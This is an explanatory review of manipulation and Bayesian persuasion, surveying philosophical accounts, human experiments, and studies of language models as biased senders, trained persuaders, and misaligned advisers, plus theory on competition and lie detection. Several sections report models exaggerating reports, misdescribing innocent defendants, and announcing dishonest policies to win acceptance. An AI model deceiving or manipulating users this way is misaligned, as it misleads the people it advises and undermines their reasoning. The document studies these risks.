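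The doctor's motive makes her conduct less objectionable. Sunstein (2023) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that ethical objections to manipulation grow stronger as the manipulator's motives become more self-interested. But her influence can be manipulative even if her motive is good. Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation includes cases where someone intentionally interferes with another person's efforts to respond to their own reasons, so that the person does the right thing for the wrong reason. Many of the doctor's patients exercise because they fear a condition they don't have, while the doctor wants them to exercise because exercise is good for everyone.

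Cohen (2025) thinks that no definition of manipulation will capture every case. *An Elusive Concept* lists "keeping someone in the dark" among the many forms of manipulation, along with flattery, leading questions and guilt trips. The book treats manipulation as a matter of degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that Cohen thinks count toward it. The prosecutor's conduct has some of these features and lacks others, so on this account it is a borderline case. He gets into the judge's head and treats her rather like a machine that convicts once the probability of guilt reaches 0.5, but he is open about his method, exploits no psychological weakness and does what she expects.

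### Steering someone with true disclosures

Knowing the whole policy protects the judge. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) shows what can happen to a player who hears only true statements but lacks this knowledge. In its model, two players take turns. Player A is cautious and judges each move by its worst possible outcome. Player B, whom the paper calls the manipulator, can truthfully reveal some of B's future moves.

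In their first example, A chooses left or right, and B then chooses between two outcomes. Left gives A a payoff of 0 or 2, and right gives A 1 or 3. With no disclosure, A chooses right because its worst outcome is better than left's. B then picks the outcome that gives A 3 and B 2.

But B can announce in advance that if A goes left, B will choose the outcome that gives A 2. Left now guarantees A 2, while right still seems to guarantee only 1, so A goes left. The announcement is true and raises the payoff A can be sure of, but A's actual payoff falls from 3 to 2, while B's rises from 2 to 3.

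Consider a longer game in which each player moves n times and always has two options. Artemov and Prud'homme call an outcome inducible if A would keep to the path leading there after learning B's moves along it. They prove that B can bring about any inducible outcome by disclosing at most n moves. With ten moves each, the game has more than a million possible endings, but B needs to disclose at most ten moves.

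This is consistent with the guarantee that a rational receiver cannot lose on average from a policy she knows, because Player A doesn't form probabilities about what B will do or ask why B revealed the plan for left but not the one for right. If B had revealed both, A would have gone right and received 3. The result depends on A's extreme caution, and Artemov and Prud'homme leave other decision rules to future work. Even so, it shows that a speaker who says only true things can make a listener worse off.

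### Which features decide the verdict

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but researchers need a working definition to measure it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), who tested an AI model at Google DeepMind, define harmful manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately "circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", such as by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which has transparent goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the target examines it.

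The committed prosecutor is mostly engaged in rational persuasion. The judge knows his goal, and his evidence holds up to her scrutiny because she has already allowed for its errors. The definition is less clear about how many of the relevant facts a persuader must provide. In the experiments, even the control group, who read information cards instead of talking to the model, saw a one-sided selection of arguments, so one-sidedness was part of the baseline and did not in itself count as manipulation.

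Akbulut and colleagues also separate process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines the target's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs if the target changes her beliefs or behavior against her own interests. The judge suffers no outcome harm on average. Neither category covers the innocent defendants, because both concern the person the persuader influences.

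The table compares a judge who knows the policy with one who has not read it and believes every report.

| Account | What decides the verdict | Judge knows the policy | Policy published but unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Whether she could easily notice the influence | No | Yes, if the policy is hard to find or understand |
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Whether reason should follow her evidence or the facts | No on the narrow reading; in some cases on the wide one | Yes, if the sender exploits her mistake |
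| Trickery (Noggle) | Whether the sender tries to cause a belief he considers faulty | Only if he knows the defendant is innocent | Yes, if he counts on her mistake |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Whether the sender deliberately lets his influence depart from her reasons | Yes, if her reasons are the facts | Yes |
| Rational manipulation (Breakey) | Whether she has a compelling reason to expect the omission | No | Yes, if he buried the policy and the other conditions hold |
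| Cluster of features (Cohen) | How many features are present, and how strongly | Borderline | Closer to a clear case |
| Working definition (Akbulut and colleagues) | Whether the sender deliberately undermines her reasoning | Probably not | Yes, if he relies on her misreading the reports |

Giving the judge a larger share of the gain would change hardly any of these verdicts about manipulation. They depend much more on what she understands about the policy and on whether the prosecutor knows the truth about a defendant when he makes his report.

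## How people and language models behave in these games

Whether a policy misleads anyone in practice depends on how fully senders use their advantage and how well receivers account for it. Researchers have studied both by paying people to play these games, and have recently given the same roles to language models.

### People reveal and trust more than theory predicts

In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory. They used five possible states and varied how far senders' interests differed from receivers'. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when interests were further apart. But messages were consistently more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than it predicts. Average payoffs for both senders and receivers were still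 very close to the equilibrium prediction.

Other experiments have found the same pattern. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of evidence offers little or no support for the prediction that senders report only an interval. Senders instead tend to add some amount to the true number, which is not an equilibrium strategy.

Lafky, Lai and Lim describe two kinds of explanation. One is that people have preferences the model omits, such as a dislike of lying. The other, called **level-k reasoning**, is that people start from the idea of an honest sender and think only a few steps ahead. Senders exaggerate and receivers discount, as in the escalation described earlier. But players who stop after a step or two never reach the equilibrium, so their messages still carry much of the information an honest report would.

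*Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, gives some support to the second explanation. The same people played a five-state game and a simpler three-state version. They revealed more than the equilibrium predicts in both, but came closer to it in the simpler one. Having fewer states makes the reasoning easier, but there is no obvious reason it should make people mind lying less.

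Receivers can trust a sender too much or too little. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) cites studies in which receivers gave a biased sender too much credence, and others in which risk aversion or general distrust led receivers to make too little use of what they heard.

### Lies that cost someone else more

Gneezy's 2005 experiments varied how much a lie would hurt the receiver. The sender saw how much each of two options, A and B, would pay each player. The receiver chose between them without seeing the amounts. The sender, who would earn more from B, could tell her truthfully that A would earn her more or falsely that B would. Most receivers followed the message. A separate group chose between the same payments directly, without having to lie.

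| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Senders who lied | People who chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Fewer people lied than chose B directly, so many people seem to dislike lying itself. Raising the receiver's loss from $1 to $10 also cut lying by about half, but part of this drop reflects reluctance to take $10 from someone to gain $1, even without lying. Dividing the share who lied by the share who chose B directly gives about 55 percent for the small loss and 40 percent for the large one, a much smaller drop.

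In Kartik's model, the cost of a lie depends on how far it departs from the truth. Gneezy's results suggest that a realistic cost would also depend on how the lie affects the listener and would vary widely between people.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Commitment should make the prosecutor's reports more informative when they are unverifiable and less informative when they are verifiable. Without commitment, he conveys nothing useful if he can say anything, but he reveals everything if he can only prove the truth or stay silent. With commitment, a prosecutor who cannot lie can promise to stay silent about all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones, and to prove the innocence of the rest. The judge's posterior probability of guilt is then 0.5 when he is silent, and she convicts those defendants, who make up 60 percent of the total.

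Frechette (2017) presented joint experiments with Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego that tested this reversal. The effects went in the predicted direction, with more commitment reducing the information conveyed when messages were verifiable and increasing it when they were not. Senders also gave more information to receivers who demanded stronger evidence, as the prosecutor does when the judge raises her threshold.

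The sizes of these effects did not match the theory. Senders conveyed more information than predicted in the verifiable treatments and less in the unverifiable ones. We would expect both errors if some senders ignored their power to commit. Bayesian persuasion therefore seems to describe how people respond to commitment better than it predicts how much they gain from it.

### Language models with a stated bias

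In a preprint, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. They tested four models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). They fixed the design for the first four in advance, with 12,000 model calls, and later extended the study to 39,569 calls.

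In each prompt, the researchers gave the model the state to six decimal places, its bias and its payoff rule, and asked for one short message. They used 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. A statistical program, the decoder, took the place of a human or model receiver. It estimated the state from each message, using other messages from the same model to learn what such messages usually meant.

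To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins and calculated how much a message reduced uncertainty about which bin contained the state. Scores range from 0, when the message removed none of the uncertainty, to 1, when it removed all of it. The averages below exclude Llama because 16.4 percent of its outputs did not follow the required format.

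| Bias | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Average score of the models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, but always far more than the equilibrium allows. They typically reported the true state plus the bias, so with a state of 0.5 and a bias of 0.12, the message was usually 0.62. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. At the larger biases, some messages must have departed from this rule, because if they had all followed it, the decoder could have recovered every state and the scores would have stayed at 1.

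This is close to what people do in laboratory experiments. It is also the first step of level-k reasoning, in which the sender expects the receiver to believe him and chooses the best message on that basis.

If we read "0.62" as a claim about the state, it is a lie when the state is 0.5. A receiver who knows the sender's bias and his habit of exaggerating subtracts 0.12 and learns the truth, so the lie does not deceive her. A credulous receiver acts on 0.62. The message deceives and damages her in Sobel's sense, because an honest "0.5" would have led her to the right belief and action.

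The credulous receiver loses 0.014 on average, the same as if she had let the sender decide. A fully rational receiver loses 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium. A gullible person who faces this kind of exaggeration therefore does better than a sophisticated one who faces a strategically vague sender, but only because the exaggeration is limited to 0.12. Kartik and colleagues' analyst, who exaggerates by several times his bias when few investors believe him, would harm the credulous receiver much more.

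The title's "truthful" therefore has to mean informative, since the typical report is false whenever the bias is above zero.

### Instructions, hints and ability

The researchers tried three prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one that stressed accurate and honest communication. They report a negligible difference between the last two. But their main measure would miss some changes in honesty, because "0.5" and "0.62" are equally informative to a decoder that has learned the offset. The fitted offsets are better evidence. Their average across all three prompts equaled the bias, whereas it would have been only about two thirds of the bias if the honesty prompt had made models report the truth.

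To test whether the models failed to play the equilibrium because they could not work it out, the researchers told them how many intervals it had and that these ran in order along the scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 ranged from 20 to 64 percent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never stated a correct interval.

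A model might do this by calculating the boundaries or by using a familiar formula with whatever number the prompt contains. To distinguish between these, some prompts gave an impossible number, such as four intervals at a bias of 0.12, where only two can exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages in this test. Every other model did so in at most 2 percent, and GPT-5.5 mostly sent labels such as "Interval 9" that fitted the false number. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore gave evidence of checking the number against the game. This does not show that it derived the equilibrium unaided, because the formula is standard and probably appears in its training data.

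Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can communicate strategically but tend not to. The evidence that they can is good, at least when the prompt supplies part of the answer. The evidence about their tendency is weaker, because vagueness never helped the sender in this experiment. The decoder learned to remove any constant exaggeration, so the sender's loss was 0.014 at a bias of 0.12. Reporting intervals would have raised that loss to 0.050. The researchers acknowledge this and say that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness helps the sender.

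### How the first analysis went wrong

The original decoder would have hidden the reasoning models' success. It took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states, which worked when every message was a bare number. But once the models knew the number of intervals, some wrote "Interval 7" and others wrote "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]". The decoder took 7 from the first message and 0.51 from the second, and treated both as points on one scale.

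At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated one of the seven correct intervals in 80 percent of its messages, but the decoder found only two intervals and gave the messages a score of 0.17. The researchers corrected the decoder by treating each format separately. They replaced a stated interval with its midpoint, kept the straight line for single numbers, and gave each label the average state at which the model had used it. The corrected decoder found six intervals and gave a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

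They also found an error in the formula that counted intervals. It penalized each extra interval so heavily that the count could never exceed two, whatever the data.

The percentages of correct intervals do not depend on either correction. The researchers extracted each stated interval directly from the text and compared it with the theoretical boundaries, without fitting anything. They made the corrections after seeing the data, which would normally be a reason for caution, but anyone can check these percentages against the messages they released.

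### Teaching models to persuade

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, tried to make language models persuade as Bayesian persuasion describes. They used the court case with the same prior and payoffs as here, along with games about recommendation letters and police patrols. In the court case, one model wrote as the prosecutor and another responded as the judge. The prosecutor chose how to present existing evidence rather than designing an investigation.

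A search program repeatedly changed each model's instructions, such as those on tone or detail, and kept the changes that improved that model's payoff. To represent commitment, the researchers put the key parts of the prosecutor's instructions into the judge's prompt. After about ten rounds, changing either model's instructions could not improve its payoff much. By then, the prosecutor reported guilty defendants as guilty and misdescribed some innocent ones, broadly as the theory predicts.

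Li and colleagues suggest that safety training may help explain why the prosecutor was so honest about guilty defendants. Their comparison with a model that lacked such training gives this some support, because that model was not always fully honest. A simpler explanation is that a prosecutor who wants convictions has no motive to misreport guilty defendants.

The experiment may not capture commitment well. When Li and colleagues removed the policy from the judge's prompt, the prosecutor's rate of lying hardly changed, although in theory the judge should then have stopped believing him. They suggest that a need to maintain a reputation took the place of commitment, but the judge model may also have made little use of the policy even when it was in the prompt.

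When the prosecutor faced the same judge over several rounds, the rate of lying rose and fell before settling fairly low. The judge could see the history and ignored the reports when the prosecutor deceived too much.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) measured persuasion on 475 claims from debate datasets. A receiver model rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7 before and after hearing from a sender model. The table shows the average rise in support. It includes a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, before and after the researchers trained it by rewarding successful persuasion.

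| Sender | Receiver | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Stronger senders persuaded more, and training made the small model more persuasive. But the receiver mattered at least as much. The untrained small model moved Mistral-7B further in three rounds than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. A persuasion score from such a test therefore partly measures how easy the receiver is to persuade.

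The setup also matches Bayesian persuasion only loosely, because the sender did not commit to a policy and, during training, knew the state before it wrote its message, as in cheap talk. A rational receiver with the right prior can't become more confident on average, although her ratings could rise if small changes in belief moved them up a step on the scale. A receiver that took too little account of the sender's motives would also give higher ratings, so higher scores could have either cause. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations, and these reviewers judged the receiver's changes of opinion to be reasonable. This makes the receiver more plausible but does not show that it allowed for one-sided evidence.

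### Announcing one's own dishonesty

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, dropped the requirement that the receiver know the sender's policy in advance. Instead, the sender describes it in the message. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance he is lying. He then describes the car and explains why buying it is still a good bet. Some senders wrote out the calculations, while others made the same argument in everyday language.

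The researchers tested eight sender models on 100 scenarios and counted how often receiver models accepted the proposal. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had the probabilities and payoffs, it succeeded 98 percent of the time with calculations and 83 percent with everyday language, compared with 58 percent for ordinary persuasion and 56 percent for a version that used more rhetorical technique. When the models had to infer the probabilities and payoffs from the story, calculations lost most of their advantage, succeeding 87 percent of the time against 84 percent for ordinary persuasion. Everyday language succeeded 96 percent of the time.

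In a further test, calculations often persuaded even when they were wrong or irrelevant. With receivers that knew about Bayesian persuasion, correct calculations succeeded 80 percent of the time, incorrect ones 56 percent, and ones unrelated to the decision 75 percent. He and colleagues conclude that much of the effect comes from the authority that mathematics lends to a message.

The more basic difficulty is that nothing holds the sender to the odds he announces. Suppose the prosecutor announces the policy that works best against a rational judge and then calls everyone guilty. If the judge believes the announcement, she convicts every defendant, just as the credulous judge did. She doesn't take his verdicts literally, but she does take his description of his policy literally, and that description is also cheap talk. The success rates measure how often receivers accept, not how well they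 decide, so they would be just as high if this happened.

He and colleagues also asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages, who preferred the Bayesian ones 63 percent of the time. The human judges tended to favor everyday language, while language models acting as judges favored explicit calculations. A message that persuades a model may therefore not persuade a person.

### Advisers whose payoffs nobody has written down

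In all these games, the researchers chose the sender's payoff, so they could compare its messages with a known incentive. This is very hard to do with an adviser in actual use. A deployed model's tendencies come from its training and its operator's instructions, and the prompt need not specify the gap between the action the model steers the user toward and the one that is best for the user.

The games can show what a model can do with a stated goal and how its messages change with that goal. They are most relevant to an assistant whose operator writes an incentive into its instructions, such as a sales target that the customer can't see. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' study, a single number in the prompt shifted the models' reports by that amount. A shop's instructions would be less precise, and its assistant would describe products rather than numbers, so the size of the effect there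 is unknown.

These games can't show what a model favors when nobody has assigned it a bias. With a bias of zero, every model in that study reported the state exactly, which suggests that they can follow the task. But the state was a random number between 0 and 1, which gives a model no reason to favor one answer over another. A choice between two medicines, or between the operator's product and a rival's, might give it a reason.

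The results also don't show how a user could correct the advice she gets. The decoder could remove the exaggeration because it had many messages from the same model, along with the true states. A user who has one recommendation and no record of the truth can't estimate the offset. If she knew that an adviser's bias was 0.12 but not its direction, a report of 0.62 would fit a true state of either 0.5 or 0.74. She would need to learn how some of the cases had turned out before more reports could help her decide which way to adjust.

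## What protects a user from a misaligned adviser

A user who cannot correct for her adviser's bias might still benefit from the advice if the adviser had to reveal useful information to get what it wants. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on how much she can gain this way from a single misaligned adviser, meaning one whose goals differ from hers.

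### One adviser and many questions

In their model, the state is a string of n bits. The user guesses every bit and earns 1 for each correct guess. The adviser sees the string and earns 1 for each bit the user guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct. As in Bayesian persuasion, the adviser commits to a signaling policy that the user knows. The court case is the version with one bit, where 1 means guilty. With more bits, the judge rules on several defendants at once, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible.

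Let pᵢ be the prior probability that bit i is 1. On her own, the user guesses the likelier value of each bit, so her expected score R₀ is the sum of max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ). If the adviser uses a policy that is best for itself, her expected score R satisfies:

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2

The advice can therefore close at most half the gap between the user's unaided score, R₀, and a perfect score, n. She is right at least half the time on her own, so n is at most 2R₀, and her score with the advice, R, is at most 1.5R₀.

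The proof first shows that a high score for the adviser limits the user's score. For each bit, add 1 if the guess is correct and another 1 if the guess is 1. The total is always 1 when the true bit is 0, and either 2 or 0 when it is 1. Averaging and summing over the bits gives R + S ≤ n + P, where S is the adviser's expected score and P is the sum of the pᵢ.

The adviser can always get a fairly high score. Suppose it draws a decoy string at random from the prior and shows the user both strings without saying which is real. She considers them equally likely, so she is willing to guess 1 for any bit that is 1 in either string. For a bit that is 1 with prior probability p, this happens with probability 2p − p². The adviser would score p on that bit by telling the truth, and at most min(1, 2p) under any policy. The decoy policy scores at least the average of these two values. If M is the sum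 of the maximums min(1, 2p) over all bits, the adviser's best policy therefore scores at least (M + P)/2. Substituting R₀ = n + P − M into the first inequality then gives the bound.

The bound limits how much the user can benefit, but it does not guarantee that she benefits at all. In the court case, it caps the judge's probability of a correct verdict at 0.85, but the prosecutor's best policy leaves that probability at 0.7, the same as without his report. The same is true for any number of independent bits, because the adviser can apply the prosecutor's policy to each one separately. A judge facing ten unrelated defendants, each with a 0.3 prior probability of guilt, gets seven verdicts right on average with or without the reports.

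When the bits are related, a message about one also changes the user's beliefs about the others, which can make it harder for the adviser to keep her uncertain. The effect is small if the relationship is weak. If every string of bits is at least 90 percent as likely as it would be under independence, the user's score rises by at most 20 percent.

Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits, five of which have a prior of 0.5 and one a prior of 0.4. The user scores 3.1 alone and 3.9 under one of the adviser's best policies, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. From one of the messages, she learns that the string is either 100101 or 100110, and she guesses 100111, which gets five bits right either way. The highest ratio possible in any such game therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, but nobody has found its exact value.

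Even this gain depends on how the adviser breaks a tie. The adviser scores 5 under the policy, but it would also score 5 by saying nothing, because the user would be indifferent about the five even bits and could guess 1 for all of them. Yachbes and Tardos assume that the adviser breaks such ties in the user's favor, but it could equally stay silent and leave her at 3.1.

### Competition between advisers

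A rival with different goals can reveal what the first adviser hides. Suppose the defendant has a lawyer who wants an acquittal whatever the facts, and either lawyer can investigate any question the other leaves open. Under the prosecutor's best policy, the judge convicts 600 of 1,000 defendants, each with a posterior probability of guilt of 0.5. The defense could commission a test that confirms the guilt of 20 of them. Only 280 of the remaining 580 are guilty, so the judge's posterior for that group falls to 0.48 and she acquits them all.

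The prosecutor would then want a test that clears some innocent defendants and raises the judge's posterior probability of guilt for the rest back to 0.5. Whenever the judge is uncertain, one of the lawyers can gain by adding information, so in equilibrium the judge learns the truth.

Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica studied competition between senders more generally and, according to Yachbes and Tardos, found conditions under which senders reveal at least as much when they compete as when they collude. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) explains why full disclosure can be an equilibrium even for senders who dislike it. If two senders both reveal everything, neither can hide anything by changing only its own policy.

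But the receiver may not get that equilibrium. Two prosecutors who both want convictions could settle on one using the 60 percent policy while the other says nothing. Neither could do better, because no policy gets convictions in more than 60 percent of cases. Advisers who want different things do help the judge.

Collina and colleagues make this idea precise. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of adviser i. Their condition is that some weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy, for every action and state:

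|Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

In other words, some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs is within ε of the user's payoff, apart from a constant. The set of all weighted averages of the advisers' payoffs is called their convex hull. No single adviser's payoff has to be close to the user's.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's payoff rewards good treatment but also favors its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, and each model's payoff is the doctor's payoff plus b if she prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the two models' payoffs is then the doctor's payoff plus b/2 whichever drug she prescribes, so their biases cancel out and ε is zero. If there is also a third drug with no sponsored model, the average favors the first two over it by b/2, and the best choice of c leaves an ε of b/4.

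The theorem shows that in every equilibrium among the misaligned advisers, the user gets at most 2ε less than someone with a perfectly aligned adviser. With three drugs and two sponsored models, the doctor loses at most b/2.

To see why, suppose one of the advisers switches to the policy that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user then learns her best action and takes it, no matter which adviser switched. In equilibrium no adviser gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise. That average is within ε of the user's payoff, apart from the constant, so her payoff before the switch was already within 2ε of what she would get with an aligned adviser.

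This argument assumes that an aligned adviser could show the user her best action. Collina and colleagues also prove the result for a user who tries all the advisers and then uses only the one that serves her best. That version needs no assumption about how much an aligned adviser could teach her, because she would pick any adviser that switched to the aligned policy.

The two lawyers in court don't meet the condition. Neither lawyer's payoff depends on guilt, so any average of their payoffs is at least 0.5 away from the judge's, and the theorem guarantees her nothing. She learns the truth anyway, so the condition isn't necessary for good advice, though it is sufficient.

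### How far the competition result reaches

The guarantee assumes that the user knows every adviser's policy, interprets messages correctly and responds optimally. The advisers must also commit to their policies and reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues argue that commitment is a reasonable description of current language models, because a company trains a model at great expense and then deploys it with fixed weights. They add that theories that don't assume commitment may become more relevant as AI agents start to change over time.

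Reaching an equilibrium may be difficult. According to Yachbes and Tardos, Safwan Hossain and colleagues (2024) proved that computing even one sender's best response to the others is NP-hard, and that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. No known method efficiently solves all problems of either kind. Collina and colleagues describe the first result as being about the receiver's best response. On either reading, a guarantee that holds in equilibrium may not apply to real advisers and users.

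The condition on payoffs could also fail. Collina and colleagues suggest that it might hold by chance if developers try to align their models and err in different directions, since the errors would average out. With ten actions, ten states and payoffs between 0 and 1, their formula gives 415 models as enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 percent probability. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the formula assumes that the errors are independent. Companies that train on similar data with similar methods are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and adding more models would not average out a bias that they all share.

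In a test of the condition, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 variations of a prompt, and weighted averages of those ratings were fitted to its ratings under the original prompt. The best weighted average had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single variation. The same method reduced the error by about 71 percent when matching people's average movie ratings. A simple average did worse on the movies than the best single variation, so the weights matter, but the theorem holds even if nobody knows them.

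These results are encouraging but do not show that the condition holds. They measure average error, whereas the theorem requires a small error for every action and state. In the moral test, the "user" was also a language model.

The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most of these games, adding a second adviser improved her outcome significantly.

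Another problem is that users want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) compare companies that can give each user a separate policy with companies that must use one policy for everybody, as when they release a model for anyone to download. They assume that each company's payoff is roughly a sum of separate parts, one per user, and that each user's payoff is close to a combination of the parts that concern her. Under these assumptions, if policies are personalized, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned adviser that had the information all the companies share.

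When each company uses a single policy for all users, some equilibria give users almost no useful information. A company may withhold a fact from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it. A stronger condition, that each company's own payoff is close to a combination of users' payoffs, rules out such equilibria under some further assumptions.

Personalization protects users when advisers compete, because a rival can offer any badly served user something better without changing what it tells everyone else. If there is only one adviser, it can exploit each user by tailoring its persuasion to them.

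### Detecting lies

A user who has only one adviser might instead rely on a fact-checker. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, add one to the persuasion model. The fact-checker flags each lie with probability q and never flags a true statement. The sender knows q and commits to a policy.

If the prosecutor kept his original policy, the detector would help the judge. It would expose some of his lies about the 300 innocent defendants he calls guilty, and unflagged "guilty" reports would become more convincing. But he can then lie more and still persuade the judge. With a detector that catches half of all lies, he calls 600 innocent defendants guilty instead of 300. The detector exposes 300 of these lies, and the judge convicts the other 300 innocent defendants, as many as before.

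The table applies Min and Ederer's formulas to the court case.

| Share of lies detected | Innocent defendants reported "guilty" | Guilty defendants reported "innocent" | Convictions, as a share of all defendants | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 25% | 57% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 86% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 95% | 56% | 47% | 83% |

The judge gains only if q is above a threshold, which depends on her prior μ and the posterior t that she requires:

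1 − μ(1 − t) ÷ [t(1 − μ)]

In the court case, the threshold is 4/7, or about 57 percent. At that point the prosecutor is calling every innocent defendant guilty, and so cannot offset a better detector by lying more. If the judge required a posterior of 0.9, the threshold would be about 95 percent. A more demanding judge therefore needs a much better detector before it helps her, and any money she spends on one below the threshold is wasted.

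Above the threshold, the prosecutor also starts to call guilty defendants innocent, and the judge still convicts them. If the detector flags the report, she knows that the defendant is guilty. If it misses the lie, she convicts because half of the unflagged "innocent" reports are about guilty defendants. At q = 0.8, the prosecutor gets convictions in 47 percent of cases with this policy, compared with 44 percent if he called everyone guilty.

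With more than two states, even a perfect detector may not help. Suppose a used car can be good, fair or bad, and the seller describes all the good cars and some of the bad ones as "fair". The buyer learns from the detector that "fair" is false, but not whether the car is good or bad. Min and Ederer prove that detection does not change either party's payoff when the receiver has two actions and there are more than two states.

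These results assume that the sender doesn't mind being caught. A penalty for each exposed lie would give him a reason to lie less, as lying costs do in Kartik's model. The results also depend on the sender's power to commit. Min and Ederer cite work by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas in which detection does reduce lying under cheap talk, where the sender cannot commit.

When commitment is only partial, a better lie detector can make the judge less accurate. Suppose the prosecutor's announced policy binds him only one third of the time. As with a weak institution, his "guilty" reports are not credible enough to get a conviction. If the detector catches 35 percent of lies, his best strategy is to call guilty defendants innocent and hope the detector exposes the lie. The judge reaches the right verdict in 80.5 percent of cases. If the detection rate rises to 36 percent, unflagged "guilty"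 reports become just credible enough to persuade her. He goes back to exploiting them, and her accuracy falls to 70 percent.

Checking can have unwelcome effects in other models too. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), the sender's best public messages become less informative as verification gets easier, and once it is easy enough, he turns to falsification and then to repression. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study senders who cannot commit and detectors that sometimes raise false alarms. In their numerical results, deceptive senders sometimes benefit from a more accurate detector. They also find that a detector designed to catch as many lies as possible encourages more honesty than one designed to avoid false alarms.

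### When an opponent reacts

Competition and lie detection protect a user by giving her more information. A rational receiver who decides alone cannot lose on average from information she understands, but she can if someone else responds to what she knows. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI that wants to help a "defender" against an "attacker" in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*.

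Sometimes the AI's help is merely useless to the defender because her opponent hears it too. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. They share its value equally if both or neither find it, and otherwise the finder keeps it all. Without advice, each expects half the value. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, her expected share rises to three quarters, but if both players hear the advice, it remains one half.

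In games where the players' interests are not completely opposed, an AI that has exactly the same goals as the defender can make her worse off. In one example, the state is A or B with equal probability. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses L or R at the same time. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

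| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and chooses R, which gives the defender 3. If the AI can privately tell the defender the state, it does, and she guesses, because a correct guess is always worth 1 more to her than no guess. The attacker knows the AI is there and chooses L, which leaves the defender with 2. The AI's advice is true, private and well meant, but she would have been better off if it could have promised to say nothing.

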